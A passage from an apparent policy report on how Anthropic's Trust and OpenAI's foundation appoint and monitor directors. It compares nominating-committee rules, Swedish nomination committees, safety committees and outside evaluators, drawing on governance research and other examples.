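The committee then recommends someone to the full board. The board can normally appoint that person to the vacancy at once or nominate them for election at the next annual meeting. Shareholders who dislike the choice can nominate a rival, but they have to pay for their own campaign, and few do.

Suppose twelve people are qualified for a seat and four of them would be willing to dismiss the chief executive. A shortlist of three drawn at random has about a 75% chance of including at least one of the four. If the person drawing up the shortlist prefers the other eight, it may include none, and the voters will not know who was left out. The job description can have the same effect before the shortlist is drawn up. A committee that asks for experience of running a large technology company excludes most safety researchers and former regulators without rejecting any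 of them individually.

A right of consent gives its holder less control than the power to draw up the shortlist. When trustees propose a candidate and a committee has to agree, the committee can block that person only by refusing them, and the trustees can then propose someone else or complain in public. Whoever controls the shortlist can leave a person off it without having to refuse anyone.

### What the stock exchanges require

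Both major American stock exchanges have tried since 2003 to keep executives out of nominations. The New York Stock Exchange's Rule 303A.04 requires a nominating committee made up entirely of independent directors, with a written charter that sets out its job. Nasdaq's Rule 5605(e) allows either a committee of independent directors or a majority of the board's independent directors, in a vote limited to them, to select or recommend candidates.

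Executives, other employees and close relatives of executives cannot count as independent. Before treating any other director as independent, the board must conclude that the director has no relationship that would interfere with his or her judgment. In exceptional circumstances, Nasdaq lets a director who fails the test serve for up to two years on a nominating committee of at least three members. This exception does not cover current executives, employees or relatives of executives. Newly listed companies have a year to bring their committees into full compliance.

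Neither exchange applies its nomination rule to a board seat if someone else has the legal right to nominate the director. The Trust would therefore not need to ask a committee of independent directors before choosing directors for the seats it fills, even if Anthropic had no other exemption.

The larger exemption is for a controlled company, in which one person, group or company holds more than 50% of the voting power for electing directors. A controlled company does not need a majority of independent directors, and its executives can sit on its nominating and compensation committees. It still needs an independent audit committee, and its independent directors must still meet regularly without management. It must also tell investors that it is using the exemption and why it qualifies.

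The exemption makes sense for a company with a majority owner. That owner can outvote everyone else, so an independent committee could not impose a director the owner did not want. The owner also has money at stake, which is a reason to watch the managers.

### How the Trust let an executive onto the committee

The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes the company as controlled, but accounts differ on whose power gives it that status. The Legal 500 connects the status with the founders' Class F share. KSL attributes it to the Trust's power over the board, as does UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, a summary of CNBC's report on the prospectus.

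The second explanation fits the rule better, because the Trust elects four of the seven directors and the founders' share decides only the other three seats. It also means Anthropic would keep the exemption when the founders' share lapses. If shareholders dissolved the Trust before then, the founders would presumably control the election of every director, and the company would still qualify.

Anthropic uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee, according to KSL. The ordinary rule would have barred her because she is the company's president and the chief executive's sister. Nasdaq's two-year exception would not have applied to her.

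This is an odd use of the exemption, which is based on the assumption that a controlling holder will look after its own interests in nominations. Anthropic's controlling holder is a trust that the company created to check its managers, yet one of those managers gets the committee seat. The Trust's power over the board therefore gives an executive more say over nominations than she could have at a company with no controlling shareholder.

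Her membership makes little practical difference for three of the board's seats. The founders control the vote for those directors, so they could reject an independent committee's candidates and elect their own. Her membership matters most for the Trust seat that requires the committee's consent.

How much Amodei's seat on the nominating committee matters depends on who else is on it. KSL names no other member, though it names both members of the board's safety and risk committee, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. If the nominating committee had two members and decided by majority, Amodei could block a candidate alone, but if it had three, two Trust-elected directors could outvote her. Jesse Fried describes the committee as founder-controlled, which suggests that the founders are in the stronger position, but the other members' names would settle whether they are.

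Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the trustees also notify the committee before they appoint a new trustee. Notice is a lighter duty than the consultation Anthropic described earlier, so the trustees may have gained a little independence if notice replaced consultation. An executive on the committee would still hear about a prospective trustee in time to object informally.

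None of these accounts describes a right for the committee to propose candidates for the three seats that the Trust fills freely. The trustees can look for their own candidates or ask the company for suggestions. If they rely heavily on the company's suggestions, it will have some control over the shortlist whatever the charter provides.

The remaining Trust-elected directors might also be able to fill an empty Trust seat. Under Delaware's default rule, when a class of shares elects certain directors, the remaining directors elected by that class can fill a vacancy among them. Anthropic's charter may provide otherwise. Financial Express listed only six directors in November 2026, six months after Jay Kreps left, so his seat was apparently still empty.

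Directors have a financial reason to want the approval of anyone who can end their time on the board. According to Financial Express, Anthropic's policy from September 2026 pays outside directors $100,000 a year in cash and, from 2027, another $325,000 in stock. Narasimhan gets $30,000 more for chairing the compensation committee. If he held the seat that requires consent, and the requirement also covered re-election, he would oversee executives' pay while one of those executives helped decide whether he stayed. Anthropic could address that worry by naming the director who holds the seat.

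There is a reasonable case for having Amodei on the committee, since she knows the business and can help persuade good candidates to join. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law told Stokel-Walker that the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. The same applies when founders help choose directors. But Amodei could advise the committee without having a vote, as executives do at most listed companies.

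Sam Altman, by contrast, cannot join OpenAI's nominating committee because it admits only independent directors, but he still sits on the foundation's board. Unless he stays out of the board's decisions on appointments, he has one of eleven votes on who will supervise him.

Anthropic will probably have to disclose more about how it nominates directors in 2027. Before an annual meeting, American companies must tell shareholders whether the nominating committee has a charter and where to read it. They must also say what kind of person or firm recommended each new candidate on the company's ballot, such as an outside director, the chief executive, another executive or a search firm. These disclosures may reveal little about the Trust's candidates, since public shareholders do not vote on them.

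### What happens when chief executives help to choose

The best-known study of executive involvement dates from before the exchanges' rules, when companies could choose whether the chief executive took part. *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members* (Shivdasani and Yermack, 1999) examined 341 Fortune 500 companies in the mid-1990s. It counted a chief executive as involved if he or she sat on the nominating committee or if the company had none.

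They then sorted the new directors by their ties to the company. Some were independent outsiders, and others were "gray" outsiders, who did not work for the company but had a conflict of interest, such as a lawyer or banker might have if the company were a client. Companies with an involved chief executive appointed fewer independent directors and more gray ones. Share prices also reacted significantly less favorably to the appointment of an independent director when the chief executive had been involved.

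The share price result is the more interesting of the two. Both groups of new directors passed the same test of independence, but investors seem to have thought that those chosen with the chief executive's help would supervise less well. A formal test can exclude people with business ties to the company, such as its banker, but not an acquaintance of the chief executive who rarely challenges anyone.

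The study cannot show that committee membership caused the difference. A powerful chief executive may get both a seat on the committee and a compliant board, and might get a compliant board even without the seat. Shivdasani and Yermack also found that companies had recently been removing chief executives from the nominating process, and those companies may have been better run in other ways.

In *CEO Involvement in Selecting Board Members, Audit Committee Effectiveness, and Restatements*, Carcello, Neal and colleagues (2011) studied accounting errors serious enough for companies to correct their published results. Companies with independent and financially expert audit committees made fewer of these corrections, but only where the chief executive had no part in selecting directors. This supports the suspicion that qualifications matter less when directors supervise the person who chose them.

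The change in the exchanges' rules gave researchers a better test because it forced some companies to alter their boards. *Board Structure and Monitoring* (Guo and Masulis, 2015) compared these companies with those that already complied. Directors became more likely to dismiss a chief executive after poor performance at companies that had to make their boards or nominating committees more independent. The effect for nominating committees appeared even at companies whose boards already had an independent majority.

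That is fairly strong evidence that the committee matters separately from the rest of the board. It applies less directly to an AI developer's safety decisions, because Guo and Masulis measured whether directors punished poor performance for shareholders. A board quick to do that might put more pressure on a chief executive to release a model early. Their result suggests that independent nominations make directors readier to act, but it doesn't show which problems those directors will act on.

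A formally independent nominating committee can also choose people whom directors already know. *Director Appointments* (Cai, Nguyen and Walkling, 2022) found that 69% of new directors had professional ties to someone already on the board, although only 13% of potential candidates had such ties. Appointing a familiar candidate can be sensible, because a director who has worked with someone knows things that an interview would not reveal, but it can also be cronyism. *The Nominating Committee Process* (Clune, Hermanson and colleagues, 2014), based on interviews with twenty members of American nominating committees, found that chief executives often still had a say.

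Rules that exclude executives can also hurt a company's performance. *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) studied companies that had to add outside directors under the new rules. Performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the business and worsened where they could not. A frontier AI developer seems likely to belong to the second group, since much of what a director needs to know is technical, secret and only months old. The answer might be to choose outsiders who understand the technology, rather than to let executives make the choice.

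### Sweden's committee outside the board

Under the Swedish Corporate Governance Code, the shareholders' meeting, rather than the board, appoints a nomination committee or decides how to form one. Usually, the three to five shareholders with the most votes each name a representative in the autumn, and the chair of the board often joins them. The committee proposes directors, a chair, directors' fees and an auditor to the next annual meeting.

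The Code sets limits on who can belong:

- The committee must have at least three members, and most of them must be independent of the company and its management.
- The chief executive and other senior managers may not be members.
- At least one member must be independent of the largest shareholder by votes.
- Directors may be members but may not form a majority or chair the committee.

The company must publish the members' names, and the shareholders they represent, at least six months before the annual meeting. Members must act for all shareholders, whoever appointed them. A company can depart from the Code if it explains why.

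| | Ordinary American listed company | Anthropic | Swedish listed company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the committee sits | Within the board | Within the board | Outside the board |
| Can executives be members? | No | Yes; the president is one | No |
| Who elects the candidates it proposes | Shareholders, who rarely have an alternative | In effect the founders, for three seats | Shareholders, the largest of whom helped draw up the list |

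The American rules keep executives off the committee but still let directors nominate their own successors, and directors usually renominate themselves. In Sweden, a committee on which directors are a minority nominates the board. Its members often represent enough votes to decide the election, so they have good reason to take the job seriously, and a director who has lost their confidence is unlikely to be re-elected at the next annual meeting.

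There is little evidence that Swedish nomination committees produce better boards. Nachemson-Ekwall and Mayer (2018) compared Swedish and British practice in *Nomination Committees and Corporate Governance* and argued that the Swedish model gets institutional investors involved in choosing directors. That seems plausible, but it is more about investors' engagement than companies' results. Swedish companies also tend to have large, long-standing owners, who would probably influence the board under any rules. Since nearly all listed companies in Sweden use the model, researchers have few companies without it to compare them with.

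Critics object that shareholders' representatives do not attend board meetings, so they cannot know which skills are missing or which directors never read the board papers. In Sweden, the board evaluates its own work each year and shares the results with the committee, which can also interview directors. This partly answers the objection, but most of the information comes from the people the committee is judging, and a chair who also sits on the committee has a great deal of influence over how the other members understand it. If directors tell the committee more, its members may learn inside information that prevents their funds from trading the company's shares.

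In 2016 Chris Philp, a Conservative member of the British parliament, proposed committees of large shareholders that would have a say on directors and executive pay. The government consulted on shareholder committees but did not require them.

### What an AI developer would have to change

At Anthropic, the hard part would be deciding which shareholders counted. If the company ranked them by votes, the founders would come first. The Code would stop them from putting an executive on the committee, but they could appoint someone they trusted and still reject the committee's candidates for the general seats.

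Assigning nomination committee seats by economic stake would favor Amazon and Google, which Zinner puts at 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic's stock after the offering. Both are also suppliers to Anthropic, and Google makes a competing model. Their Class N shares carry no vote in board elections, but committee seats would give them influence over who becomes a director.

A committee drawn from the largest public holders of Class A stock would avoid both problems, though American securities law might deter them from joining. Large investment funds can usually report their holdings on a short form because they do not try to influence control of a company. If they jointly chose a company's directors, regulators might treat them as a group and require much fuller disclosure. Many of these funds also own shares in Anthropic's competitors.

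Even a committee of willing, well-informed funds would represent shareholders, and the Trust exists because Anthropic thought shareholders already had enough influence over directors. To serve the Trust's purpose, the company would have to change the Swedish committee's membership as well as its position. The committee might include one or two investors alongside AI researchers and people with experience of regulating dangerous industries. It could propose several candidates for each Trust seat, and the trustees could choose among them. The founders could promise to vote for the committee's candidates for the other three seats. Without that promise, the committee could only advise on those seats.

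OpenAI would need fewer formal changes, because its foundation already elects every director. It could create a nomination committee outside the company's board, with the two directors who sit only on the foundation's board, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, and at least one member from outside both organisations. Altman could not be a member. The foundation's full board would still make the appointments, so the company's directors would cast most of the votes on the committee's proposals.

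Anthropic could make a much smaller change than adopting the Swedish model by letting the committee's independent members decide on the Trust's fourth seat. Amodei would give her opinion but not vote. The founders would still elect three directors, and the Trust would no longer need an executive's vote to complete its majority.

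## Whether the body that appoints directors should also monitor the company

Trustees who appoint a good director still need to check regularly whether that director is doing the job. Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023 as a body that would choose directors and mostly stay out of ordinary business. It has since given the trustees regular briefings, a say over outside reviewers and, in one situation, a right of approval. OpenAI put its main safety monitor inside the body that appoints directors. Both developers combine appointment with monitoring, so the practical question is how much monitoring an appointing body should do and what it should leave to others.

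### What Anthropic's trustees get to see

Under an agreement with Anthropic, the trustees can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose, according to Morley and colleagues. This might include money for their own experts. Anthropic can refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding unreasonable expense. The exception for expense looks narrow, because the cost must "manifestly" exceed the benefit to the Trust. The bigger difficulty is that trustees have to know what to ask for, and the charter's advance notices cover only certain major actions.

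The trustees also receive some information without requesting it. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, that took effect in July requires the company to brief the trustees regularly on model training, tests of dangerous capabilities, safeguards and risk analyses. Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It sends the trustees each report, the executives' decisions and employees' feedback on the report.

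That feedback may be the most useful item for trustees who want to judge people as well as models, because it can show that executives overrode a warning. The policy does not specify how many briefings or trustee meetings to hold, but its timetable for Risk Reports implies two to four a year.

Employees can anonymously report breaches of the policy, and the board receives an update on these reports every quarter. If Anthropic confirms a report that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly tell the board, but it has no duty to tell the Trust. Trustees who want to know how directors respond to warnings may therefore have to ask for the reports or hear about them from the directors.

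The trustees also advise Anthropic's leadership on major decisions about AI's risks and effects on society, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. They reportedly advised on the release of Claude Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Mythos to around 40 organisations doing defensive cybersecurity work (Fortune, 2026).

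Anthropic announced that restriction a week before announcing that the Trust had appointed a majority of the board. Any influence the trustees had must have come from persuasion, or from everyone's knowledge that their appointees would soon hold a majority. It is hard to say how much their advice mattered, since the founders apparently wanted to hold the model back too.

### When the trustees' approval is necessary

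Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs the policy, normally approve each Risk Report and decide what to do about the risks in it. The trustees hear afterwards. But they have a larger part in some decisions:

| Decision | Who makes it | The Trust's part |
|---|---|---|
| Approving an ordinary Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Receives the report and the decision |
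| Approving a Risk Report when the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk | The board and the Trust | Must approve |
| Holding an outside review of a report | Anthropic, which must hold one in certain cases | Can require one |
| Choosing the outside reviewers | Anthropic, after consulting the board | Must approve |
| Changing the policy | The board, on the executives' proposal | Must be consulted |

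A marginal risk argument holds that a model adds little danger because competitors' models create much of the same danger anyway. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the February 2026 version of the policy requires board and Trust approval. A second opinion on such an argument is sensible because every developer in a race can make it, and if they all accept it, the total danger grows. Trustees who own no shares have less reason to find the argument convincing.

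The approval right is weaker than it looks, partly because the executives oversee the report and so influence whether marginal risk plays a major role in it. They could not easily disguise a reliance on marginal risk, since at least 200 employees see the final report without redactions. The larger problem is that a Risk Report covers models that are already public, so the trustees may see the reasoning for a release only after it has happened. If Anthropic releases a much more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis, but the approval rule mentions only Risk Reports. A refusal would embarrass the company and might make it change course, but it might come too late to stop a launch.

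Anthropic (2026) added the powers over outside review later, on April 29, along with the duty to give regular briefings. The trustees can now ask for a review at any time. If they don't, the policy requires an outside review only of heavily redacted reports on "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of the company's researchers or double the pace of AI progress. GovAI calls this "a very high bar".

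Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend on it for their survival. They receive a report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. The trustees might have to decide before the comments arrive, though Anthropic hopes to complete reviews earlier in future.

All of these rights come from a policy that the board can change after merely consulting the Trust. The trustees' best protection is their power over board seats, since directors who voted to cut off the trustees' information might lose their own places. An independent monitor with the same rights but no say over directors would lack this protection, which is a good reason to leave some monitoring with the appointing body. The protection is incomplete, however. The Associated Press reports that the trustees need the nominating committee's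 consent to appoint or remove their fourth director.

### Anthropic's safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, according to KSL. The Trust elected Narasimhan and probably elected Liddell. Neither works for the company, so the committee looks more independent of management than the nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei.

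Both members have relevant experience from other industries. Narasimhan trained as a doctor and runs a company that cannot sell a drug until regulators have examined the evidence on its safety. Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors before he worked in the White House. But neither has made a career in AI research, and the committee has no third member to settle a disagreement or notice what the other two have missed.

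The committee's exact powers are unclear because the governance rules in the July policy give duties to the board as a whole, not to this committee. Such committees usually question managers and report to the full board, which then decides. If Anthropic's works this way, Narasimhan and Liddell could recommend that the company delay a model, but they would need two more votes to require a delay if all seven directors attended the meeting.

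This arrangement divides the work fairly clearly between the committee, which monitors the managers, and the trustees, who monitor the directors on the committee. It depends on the trustees learning what the committee asked, what answers it got and what it accepted without objection, none of which appears in a Risk Report. Anthropic could give one trustee the right to attend the committee's meetings without voting. OpenAI already gives Zico Kolter, who chairs its foundation's safety committee, a similar right at the company's board meetings.

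### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, when its nonprofit still managed the business directly. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of the original members, so he was helping to supervise his own safety decisions. He left the committee in September 2024, and Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The committee gained the power to delay a release until the company had dealt with the committee's safety concerns.

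In OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, the attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted that the committee stay with the foundation. The committee oversees safety and security across the company. Without replacing any directors, it can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Anthropic's trustees have no power as strong, and would have to persuade the directors or replace them.

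At the time of the restructuring, the committee's members were Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Nakasone is a retired general who led the National Security Agency, and Seligman is a lawyer and former Sony executive. Paul Christiano joined in September 2026. If nobody has left, three of the five members also sit on the company's board, and Kolter and Christiano would need the vote of one of those three for a majority to halt a release.

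Kolter testified that the committee twice asked for a delay and met no resistance. His testimony is the best evidence that either developer's safety monitor has affected a release. The committee did not have to issue an order, which is somewhat reassuring. But a company that readily accepts a short delay may still resist a long one, so we can infer little from these two cases about how the committee would do in a serious dispute.

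The committee can stop the release of a model, but it cannot dismiss the directors who tried to release it. Only the foundation's full board can do that, and most of its members are also company directors.

### Why two watchers may be harder to win over

The best-known formal argument for dividing supervision is an economic model in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999), by Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort. In the model, a regulated company knows more about its costs than the government does. Supervisors sometimes find proof that the company could operate more cheaply. The company would lose money if they reported it, so it is willing to bribe them with cash or favours to keep quiet.

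A single supervisor who investigates everything knows how much silence is worth to the company and can bargain accordingly. Laffont and Martimort consider dividing the investigation between two supervisors, each of whom sees only part of the evidence. Because neither knows what the other has found, each has to bargain without knowing what silence is worth. This makes corrupt deals harder to reach and reduces the reward needed to keep supervisors honest. They conclude that separation helps when supervisors might collude with the company. If supervisors were always honest, separation would not bring this benefit and might only add cost.

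The result depends on the two supervisors acting separately. If they share information and negotiate together, the company in effect faces a single supervisor again. At OpenAI, the same three people can take part in the committee's discussion of a risky release and in the company board's discussion of its commercial value. Anthropic's trustees and directors are different people, but the trustees choose most of the directors and consult the company when choosing their own successors.

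The model also fits this question only partly, because both of its supervisors gather information and neither appoints the other. It supports giving the trustees a source of information that neither they nor the company controls, but it does not justify stopping the trustees from gathering information themselves.

The same problem can arise without a bribe, because trustees already have a reason to excuse the directors they chose.

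### Why executives may tell strict monitors less

Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira explain in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007) why strict monitoring can leave a board knowing less. In their model, directors both advise and monitor a chief executive who knows more about the company than they do and likes to be in control. If he tells them what he knows, they give better advice, but they can also interfere more effectively when they disagree with his plans.

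The chief executive welcomes advice but dislikes interference, so he reveals less to directors he expects to be strict. An independent board is more willing to intervene, so he may withhold information from it. Shareholders can then do better with a friendlier board that supervises less strictly but is told more. When one board advises and another monitors, as in some European countries, Adams and Ferreira find that making the monitoring board more independent does not lead the chief executive to withhold information.

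Anthropic's announcement of Ben Bernanke's appointment describes the trustees both as advisers to the board and management on critical decisions and as a check on how the company develops AI. An executive with early doubts about a model might want the trustees' help but worry that they will remember those doubts when they next choose directors. The risk that executives will keep quiet seems greatest for informal conversations, since Anthropic has promised to send the trustees its Risk Reports whether or not it wants their advice.

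Some evidence suggests that real boards face this trade-off. In *The Costs of Intense Board Monitoring* (2011), Olubunmi Faleye, Rani Hoitash and Udi Hoitash studied boards on which most independent directors served on at least two of the main monitoring committees. Those boards were more likely to dismiss a chief executive after poor performance and paid less excess compensation. But their companies made worse acquisitions and innovated less, and these drawbacks seemed to outweigh the benefits, especially at complex businesses.

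An AI developer is complex, but the comparison is limited because Faleye and his colleagues measured costs to shareholders, and the public might accept slower innovation in exchange for fewer dangerous releases. The more useful lesson is that different people should advise and monitor. Anthropic could recruit separate advisers who have no part in judging the directors, and executives could then speak to them more freely.

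### Formal power without information

Separating appointment from monitoring can go too far, because an appointing body that knows nothing about the company will end up approving what others suggest. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, 1997) describes this problem by distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over the decision.

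In their model, a superior and a subordinate must choose among several projects, at least one of which would be disastrous. Each can put effort into finding out which project is best. A superior who succeeds picks the project he or she prefers. A superior who fails accepts the subordinate's proposal, if there is one, rather than choose blindly. If neither has learned anything, they do nothing.

Suppose a superior has formal authority over every decision but approves the subordinate's proposal when only the subordinate is informed. If the superior is informed with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, the superior really decides with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. For example, if trustees have a 10% chance of knowing enough to decide and directors have a 90% chance, the trustees make 10% of the decisions themselves and approve the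 directors' proposals in another 81%.

More monitoring gives the superior (here, the trustees) more control, but it makes the subordinate (the directors) less willing to investigate, because the superior is more likely to ignore the resulting proposal. Under a simple, invented assumption about how much effort investigating takes, the directors' chance of being informed equals 1 minus the trustees' chance. If the trustees raised their chance from 10% to 50%, the directors' chance would fall from 90% to 50%, and the chance that nobody knew enough to act would rise from 9% to 25%.

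Whether this is worth it depends on how often the two groups want the same thing. On the figures above, the trustees do better by watching little if the directors' favourite project is also theirs more than about 71% of the time. This ignores the trustees' own effort and assumes that a project they dislike is worth nothing to them. If a bad choice instead does as much harm as a good one does good, the threshold rises to about 86%. The case for close monitoring grows stronger as the possible harm increases, even when the directors usually deserve trust.

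Aghion and Tirole's model shows why Anthropic's trustees need more than a right to vote on directors. If they knew too little about the candidates, they would probably accept the company's suggestions. The model also supports some restraint in monitoring. If OpenAI's committee repeated every safety test that the company's staff had run, the staff might reasonably put less care into their own tests.

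### What an independent monitor could add

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 10% of boards fail to supervise their company properly in any year. The trustees would get a warning from the company's own reports in 30% of these cases, and from an independent monitor in 80%. Each source would also raise a false alarm about 5% of the boards that supervise properly.

| Out of 1,000 boards, 100 of which fail | Company reports | Independent monitor |
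|---|---|---|
| Failures that produce a warning | 30 | 80 |
| Failures that the trustees miss | 70 | 20 |
| False alarms | 45 | 45 |
| Chance that a warning is right | 40% | 64% |
| Chance that a board without a warning is failing | 7.6% | 2.3% |

With the independent monitor, missed failures fall from 7% to 2% of all cases. The chance that a warning is right rises from 40% to 64%, which matters because trustees will hesitate to remove a director on evidence that is more likely wrong than right. About one in three of the independent monitor's warnings is still wrong, so a warning should normally lead to further questions before trustees remove anyone.

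The company's reports are even less useful when they contain no warning. Trustees who initially put the chance that the board was failing at 10% would lower it only to 7.6% after a clean company report, compared with 2.3% after a clean result from the independent monitor.

These benefits quickly disappear if the people who receive the warnings do not want to hear them. Suppose the trustees own the independent monitor and explain away half of its warnings about directors they chose. They then act on only 40 of the 100 failures, which is not much better than relying on the company's reports. The remedy is for somebody else to receive the findings too.

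### The accounting body that appoints but does not decide

The Financial Accounting Foundation is a long-running example of separation between appointing a board and making its decisions. It is a private nonprofit that appoints the members of the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes the rules that American companies follow in their published accounts. The foundation also appoints a similar board for state and local governments. Its trustees raise money and oversee how the boards set standards, but they may not tell either board which standards to adopt.

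The FASB has seven full-time members, who must give up their previous jobs and serve five-year terms, renewable once. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which has no part in choosing them, has legal authority over public companies' accounting and monitors the standards themselves. In 1978 it refused to require the FASB's chosen method of accounting for oil and gas exploration.

Separation is workable here partly because the FASB works so openly. It holds its main deliberations in public, invites comments on published proposals, and prints the names and reasons of members who dissent from a standard. The foundation's trustees can therefore see how each member thinks before deciding on a second term. Anthropic's trustees cannot read a comparable record of their directors' disagreements about a model.

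The foundation has also influenced the standards by changing the board's voting rules. In 1990, after companies complained about the board's work, the trustees raised the majority needed for a new standard from four of seven votes to five. They restored the simple majority in 2002, after the accounting scandal at Enron. A standard with four votes would have passed under the simple majority but failed under the 1990 rule. An appointing body that can change the voting rules can therefore affect policy even if it is banned from interfering with particular decisions.

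The example supports separating appointment from monitoring where a capable outside regulator examines the work and the appointing body can see it too. An AI developer meets these conditions only partly. Much of the evidence is kept secret for good reasons, such as preventing misuse of a model, so the appointing body needs private access to it.

### The foundation that took over the board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation took a much more active role in 2025. It controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish company that makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy, through a holding company with about 28% of the shares and 77% of the votes. Kasim Kutay, the holding company's chief executive, already sat on Novo Nordisk's board, so the foundation could see some of the board's work.

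Novo Nordisk had fallen behind its American rival Eli Lilly, and by May 2025 its shares had lost more than half their value in less than a year. That month the company announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would leave. At the foundation's request, its chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, who had run the company until 2016, started attending the company's board meetings as an observer.

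By October the foundation wanted to replace much of the board. The directors proposed a smaller change, and the two sides could not agree. On October 21 Novo Nordisk announced that its chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors would leave. Kutay was the only one of the eight shareholder-elected directors who would stay. On November 14 the foundation used its votes to make its own chair, Sørensen, chair of the company as well.

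This case is the best argument for letting an appointing body see directors at work, because Sørensen had both the information and the power to act on it. He watched the board for five months and concluded that it had been too slow to recognise changes in the American market. The replacement took 24 days from the announcement. An outside monitor might have reached the same conclusion and spent years trying to persuade anyone to act.

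But the foundation could have had these benefits without making its own chair the company's chair. Sørensen now leads the board that the foundation must judge. If his strategy fails, his colleagues at the foundation will have to tell their own chair that he was wrong, and he will have good reason to ask them for more time. He could avoid most of the conflict by giving up one of the posts once the company has a permanent chair.

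The foundation also had an easier job than an AI developer's trustees would. Anyone could see Novo Nordisk's share price and its loss of customers to Eli Lilly, but a board that is careless about a rare catastrophe may report excellent results until the catastrophe happens. The foundation did not have to defy investors in general, since they also wanted the business to recover. Its success in replacing directors does not show that trustees could replace directors over a safety dispute that investors wanted them to drop.

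### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside evaluators could give trustees better information without requiring the trustees to supervise the company's daily work. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI developer, with access to its staff and systems. According to thezvi, Anthropic is willing to accept embedded evaluators even if other developers do not, but it wants the other measures in current proposals to slow AI development to apply to the whole industry.

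An embedded evaluator can notice things that the outside reviewers in Anthropic's policy usually cannot, such as a test that staff abandoned, a safeguard that they switch off under pressure, or a disagreement missing from the final draft of a report. Outside reviewers may ask follow-up questions, but the company chooses what goes into the report they read. An embedded evaluator could bring the trustees closer to the stronger monitor in the calculation above.

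The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at each nuclear power plant, where they can watch the work every day. They answer to the commission, which moves them to another site after at most seven years so that they do not become too close to the operator. An evaluator at an AI developer would be in a weaker position than these inspectors if the company paid the fees and could end the arrangement whenever it liked.

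Anthropic already needs the Trust's approval for outside reviewers of Risk Reports, and could extend that rule to the appointment and dismissal of embedded evaluators. The trustees would not need to understand every technical test to ask why the company wanted to dismiss an evaluator. Letting government testers or another outside organisation propose candidates would help protect the trustees from choosing badly.

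More sources would not automatically make the trustees' decisions easier. Suppose the trustees investigated whenever either the company's reports or the independent monitor gave a warning, and the two sources made mistakes independently. The trustees would catch 86% of failures instead of 80%, but only about half of the warnings would be correct, down from 64%. They would need to treat the sources differently, so a warning from an independent evaluator might justify an immediate inquiry, while one from the company's own report might first justify asking the evaluator to check it.

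Evaluators would also learn more about the models and the staff than about the board. They might find that a safeguard had failed, but not that a director had asked about it three times and received a false answer. To judge directors fairly, trustees would still need to read board papers, attend some meetings and speak to directors without executives present. Public companies must disclose more than private ones, and Stavros Gadinis told the Associated Press that he expects investors' questions to bring out further information about Anthropic. That should help a little, though investors will rarely hear what was said in a meeting about an unreleased model.

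Ideally, the evaluators would do the technical monitoring and the trustees would monitor how the directors respond. The evaluators should send serious findings to the board and the trustees on the same day, and also to a regulator if one has the authority to receive them. The directors could then correct a problem before the trustees considered replacing anyone, and trustees reluctant to criticise directors they had appointed would know that others had seen the same findings.

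## Advisory panels and oversight boards that cannot appoint directors

Companies have let outsiders review their AI work since at least 2014, usually without giving them any say over who sits on the board. These reviewers can warn a company or criticise it in public, but only its managers and directors can act on the findings. Most of the review panels were small and did not last. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, has lasted much longer, and a trust holds its money.

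### Google and DeepMind, 2014 to 2021

DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, made an ethics board a condition of its sale to Google in 2014. A confidential agreement reportedly gave the board control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built, which would have given it far more power than an advisory panel. The board reportedly met in 2015 at SpaceX, the rocket company run by Elon Musk. Musk was a member of the ethics board and helped found OpenAI later that year. Google never published the members' names, and there is no public sign that the board ever ruled on anything.

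DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, modelled partly on a nonprofit. Google ended the talks in 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal report that May. DeepMind had little bargaining power because Google already owned it and paid for its research.

In March 2019, Google named eight people to an external advisory council on the ethics of AI and other new technology. The council was to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member declined to serve. Nine days after announcing the council, and before it had met, Google cancelled it under pressure from employees who had no formal role in the matter.

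In 2016 DeepMind Health, the laboratory's medical division, appointed nine unpaid independent reviewers and gave them a budget, access to its staff and the freedom to publish their findings. The reviewers hired their own security testers. In their second annual report, in 2018, they pressed DeepMind to explain its business model and warned that the company could gain too much power over the health service. Later that year Google announced that it would absorb the team behind DeepMind's main medical app, and the panel ended. Google said that a panel designed for a British business would probably not suit a global one.

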